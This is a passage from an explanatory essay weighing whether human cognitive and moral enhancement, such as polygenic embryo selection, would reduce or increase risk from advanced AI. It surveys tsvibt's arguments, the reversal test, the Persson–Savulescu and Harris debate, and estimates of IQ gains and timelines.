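- **The change may cost too much.** Schools might have to rewrite their lessons, but they would pay that cost once and the benefits would last.
- **The results may be bad in ways nobody foresees.** They may also be unexpectedly good, and more intelligent people might prevent other disasters, such as pandemics.
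- **Enhancement may create different people instead of benefiting those who exist.** But growing up also changes people profoundly, and nobody thinks it is bad for children.

"The Reversal Test" offers a thought experiment. A chemical in the water is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were before it arrived. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, yet the outcome is the same as if people had enhanced themselves without any poison.

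The test is less convincing when applied to AI. A less intelligent humanity might never have invented computers, so lower intelligence might have lowered the risk. Someone who believes it would have isn't treating the present level of intelligence as special, and so passes the test. tsvibt could reply that making people less intelligent now wouldn't make them forget how to build AI.

Bostrom and Ord also admit that their test gives a less definite answer for large changes. A small change in one direction or the other will usually improve things, but a large one might overshoot the best level and make things worse. The gains that tsvibt has in mind are large, around 30 or 50 IQ points. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe.

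### Why more ability might make people safer

tsvibt also argues that extra brainpower should do more for safety than for destruction, because good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, tsvibt thinks it is much easier to build an AI that kills everyone than one that benefits people. People who only want to build a powerful AI can also learn from each failure, whereas those who want a safe one may get a single attempt and so must understand the problem in advance.

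Whether cognitive enhancement would make people more careful depends on how far they already are from being able to build dangerous AI. If they need only money and computers to build it, new ideas will mostly help with safety. If they still need new ideas to build it, smarter people could come up with those too.

tsvibt argues that more intelligence should help people judge well, act wisely and persuade a whole society to adopt better values, because these are all difficult cognitive tasks. This is a reply to people who say humanity needs better judgement and values, not higher IQs. More intelligence probably would help a little. If the weak correlation between intelligence and performance on wisdom tests (0.15) reflected cause and effect, 15 more IQ points would raise wisdom by 0.15 standard deviations, and even an enormous gain of 50 points would raise it by only half a standard deviation.

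Smarter AI developers might also notice the danger, and tsvibt expects sufficiently intelligent ones to find it vivid enough that they stop. Similarly, someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood sees the first thousand cases of a pandemic and is immediately afraid. People also recoil from a needle that has been in someone with HIV, though they can't see the virus, because they understand what it could do. Clever people can deceive themselves when their jobs depend on it, but tsvibt thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Warnings from many people who were obviously more intelligent and better informed would also be harder to dismiss.

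Many developers already see the danger and carry on because they expect their rivals to, which weakens this argument. A reader of tsvibt's work also points out that although several million people have an IQ above 145, very few of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, even now that it is widely discussed. The reader infers that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with what they call strategic competence. In reply, tsvibt is still thinking this through, but expects to conclude that enhancement would be very valuable and that finding ways to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, would also be worthwhile.

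The remaining arguments are about society as a whole. If millions of geniuses were curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI for cures. A richer society would have more time and money to watch AI companies and negotiate treaties. If enhancement were available to everyone, the majority who don't want dangerous AI would gain as much ability as the minority building it.

### The same author's case against enhancement

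In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt lists reasons why enhancement might do harm. They don't believe all of these reasons but say some give real pause.

One worry is that cognitive enhancement would help AI development more than alignment. AI companies mostly scale up ideas that already work, which takes a lot of money and large data centres. Other researchers look for fundamentally new ideas, which mainly takes brilliant people, so enhancement would probably speed up their work more. Governments would also have more trouble regulating that work, because people can do it on ordinary computers. The companies, too, could recruit enhanced people by offering high salaries.

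Alignment researchers, by contrast, can't easily experiment, since the worst problems may appear only in systems too dangerous to test. They also can't divide up the work as easily, because each has to understand which approaches others have ruled out. Alignment also takes patience and humility, which may have little to do with IQ. The author therefore thinks alignment would benefit mainly from a few extremely intelligent people, while AI development would also benefit from many who were only somewhat more intelligent.

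Even if alignment gained just as much, it might still come too late, as these invented numbers show.

| Situation | Years until dangerous AI | Years until people can align it |
|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 20 | 40 |
| AI development and alignment research both go twice as fast | 10 | 20 |
| AI development goes twice as fast and alignment research five times as fast | 10 | 8 |
| AI development stops and alignment research goes twice as fast | None while the stop holds | 20 |

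In the second row, enhancement only brings the disaster ten years closer. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares insist on stopping AI development first.

Regulation might not keep up either. Persuading the public and passing laws takes patient explanation more than brilliant ideas, and most of the people to persuade are already alive and won't get much enhancement. Present institutions are also adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in intelligence could disrupt them. As tsvibt points out, this answers the reversal test, because it is a reason the present level of intelligence might be the safest for now.

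If most people hesitate to use cognitive enhancement, those who go ahead may be unusually reckless, or may raise their children to be. Enhanced people who are always the cleverest person present might become overconfident, and an early group of them might all make the same mistakes.

The most general worry is that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. The essay's example is a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child wouldn't do much harm if it also gained an adult's self-control, but the strength alone would be disastrous.

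### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a similar worry in 2008, when they argued that cognitive enhancement is dangerous without moral enhancement, meaning improvement of people's moral motives. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
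2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals.
3. In a population of billions, some people will be immoral enough to use them.
4. People can't yet improve human morality enough to prevent this, and probably won't be able to soon.
5. So faster progress is in one respect a bad thing until they can.

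Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. If 10,000 people know how to make one, the chance that at least one of them is willing to release it is about 1%. If enhancement and better tools raise the number to a million, the chance is about 63%. Moral enhancement would have to make willing people 100 times rarer to bring the chance back to 1%.

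In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) disputes the first step. He gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who stopped a man from blowing up an aircraft with 290 people on board in December 2009. Stopping him took no longer than a mass shooting and probably saved far more people than most such shootings kill. Harris also cites the eradication of smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions.

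Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save those people only because someone was threatening to kill them. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few will ever have the chance to save as many lives. A person stays alive only while many conditions hold, and disrupting one of them can be enough to kill. Eradicating smallpox took a worldwide campaign lasting ten years, while spreading it deliberately would take much less time and knowledge. They seem to be right that killing is easier than saving lives, but Harris needs only the weaker claim that enhanced scientists could develop vaccines and other defences fast enough to keep up with new weapons. Neither side shows whether enhanced scientists could do this.

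Like Persson and Savulescu, tsvibt starts from the idea that harm is easier, but draws the opposite conclusion. If harm takes little ability, extra ability should mostly help those trying to prevent it. Persson and Savulescu are thinking of people who want to do harm but don't yet have the means, which extra ability could give them.

### Harris's reply that reasoning improves morality

Harris's main reply is that people improve morally largely by improving their thinking. Prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, such as the belief that some group is dangerous, and on careless generalization from a few cases. Education can correct both. Harris points out that racism has declined greatly over the past century through education, knowledge, public disapproval and legislation, without any biological treatment. But legislation and public disapproval can change how people act without changing how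 they reason, so not all of this progress supports Harris's claim.

Harris adds that moral enhancement wouldn't prevent disasters that result from incompetence rather than malice. Waiting for it would also let people die whom faster medical research could save. And Harris fears that biological methods might remove the freedom to do wrong, which people need for doing right to be a virtue.

Persson and Savulescu answer that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as good people today, and would be no less free. They accept that education helps against racism, but say it doesn't remove all hostility to outsiders, which can return when times are hard, as it did in Rwanda in the 1990s. People also have to want to do what they know is right. Harris admits that people are "lamentably bad" at this, and the ethics professors behaved no better than their colleagues on most matters, which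 suggests that training in moral reasoning doesn't solve this problem.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Persson and Savulescu say they never called for a halt to cognitive enhancement, since scientists may need it to discover how to improve people morally. Fenton had made that point against them in *The perils of failing to enhance*, and Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, also argue that holding back one kind of enhancement would threaten the other. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) goes further and argues that the two aims are not separate, because thinking well itself involves certain moral goods. Persson and Savulescu's later reply to Harris, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), says that biomedical moral enhancement works only in people who can reason about morality.

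People who want to kill are not the main danger from AI. Reducing malice would do little to stop a well-meaning company from misjudging a risk, and better judgement might do more. But Persson and Savulescu also want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. That could make companies less bothered by a rival winning, and so less tempted to cut corners.

The table shows what each position depends on.

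| Position | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: stop AI, then enhance researchers | The stop lasts for decades, enhanced people keep decent motives, and people far more intelligent than anyone alive can spot their own errors |
| tsvibt, part 1: more intelligence lowers the risk | Extra ability does more for alignment, regulation and judgement than for building dangerous AI |
| Persson and Savulescu: cognitive enhancement needs moral enhancement | Extra ability helps the few who would do harm more than it protects everyone else, and biology can improve moral motives |
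| Harris: don't wait for moral enhancement | Better reasoning improves conduct, and defences keep up with weapons |

### What enhancement can do now

The most direct genetic method in use is embryo selection. A couple having in vitro fertilization (IVF) produces several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, and a computer adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict each embryo's IQ. The couple then chooses the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain is roughly

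gain in IQ points = 15 × r × 0.71 × m

- 15 is the standard deviation of IQ.
- r is the correlation between the genetic score and IQ, measured among siblings so that differences between families don't inflate it.
- 0.71 is the square root of a half. It appears because genetic variation among siblings is about half that in the population.
- m is how far the best embryo's score tends to be above the average for the batch, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for 5 embryos and 1.54 for 10.

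The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* assumes that a polygenic score could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ within families. The square root of 0.14 is 0.37, so choosing the best of 10 embryos would give a gain of 15 × 0.37 × 0.71 × 1.54, or about 6 points. By comparison, a person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

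Predictors have improved since then. Among siblings, the scores from a commercial predictor from 2026 have a correlation of about 0.45 with underlying ability, after correcting for the unreliability of short tests, though its developers keep the full method secret. A correlation that high would raise the gain from choosing among 10 embryos to about 7 points. Choosing among 5 would give between 5 and 6 points, and even 1,000 would give only about 15. The Infinitesimal describes even 10 healthy embryos as quite optimistic.

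Nobody yet knows how well polygenic embryo screening works in practice. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, advises against routinely using such screening on its own to choose embryos. Researchers haven't fully tested the scores in embryos or established the screening's long-term effects on children's health.

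A gain of 7 IQ points would not produce anyone more intelligent than Einstein, but it could still matter if everyone had it. The share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 180, assuming the spread of scores stayed the same. If only 1% of children had the gain, the number of such people would rise by about 3%.

Schooling can raise IQ by a similar amount. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points, depending on how researchers measured the effect. This is useful for people who would otherwise leave school early, but most AI researchers have already spent about 20 years in education, so more schooling could do much less for them.

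Moral enhancement is less developed than cognitive enhancement. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2017) concludes that stimulating the brain from outside the skull may change some of a person's moral decisions but is unlikely to make anyone morally better in general. Persson and Savulescu cite drugs that lower the sex drive of people who might abuse children as one example of a biological treatment that works. The treatment prevents one kind of harm without making anyone more just or altruistic, and they admit that broader methods are not imminent.

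### How long enhancement would take

A child born in 2027 from an embryo selected in December 2026 could finish a first degree in about 2048 and start work as a trained researcher in 2052, at 25. Yudkowsky and Soares also want enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work on alignment, so a solution might not come until the 2060s or 2070s, even if selection worked far better than it does.

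Stronger methods would take longer still. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-screening company Herasight says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". His priority is in vitro gametogenesis, which would turn ordinary cells into eggs and so give couples many more embryos to choose from.

In a comment on the second essay, tsvibt guesses that scientists could develop a strong genetic method within 5 to 10 years if they had $200 million to $1 billion. The first children would then be born between about 2032 and 2037 and turn 25 between 2057 and 2062. In what they call a wild guess, another commenter expects even a gain of 20 to 30 points to take around 50 years, because regulators would first want to see one lightly modified generation grow up safely.

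AI is improving much faster. The share of Anthropic's research that AI does largely on its own rose from 1% to 26% in less than nine months. The same commenter expects AI to match people at most tasks within 5 to 20 years. Even if that takes 20 years, until about 2046, a child born in 2027 would still be a teenager.

Embryo selection can therefore help with alignment only if AI progress turns out much slower than it now looks, or if people stop it for at least 25 years. Enhancing living adults would avoid most of that wait. Brain implants or signalling molecules might do this in theory, tsvibt says, but neither has yet made a healthy adult dramatically more intelligent.
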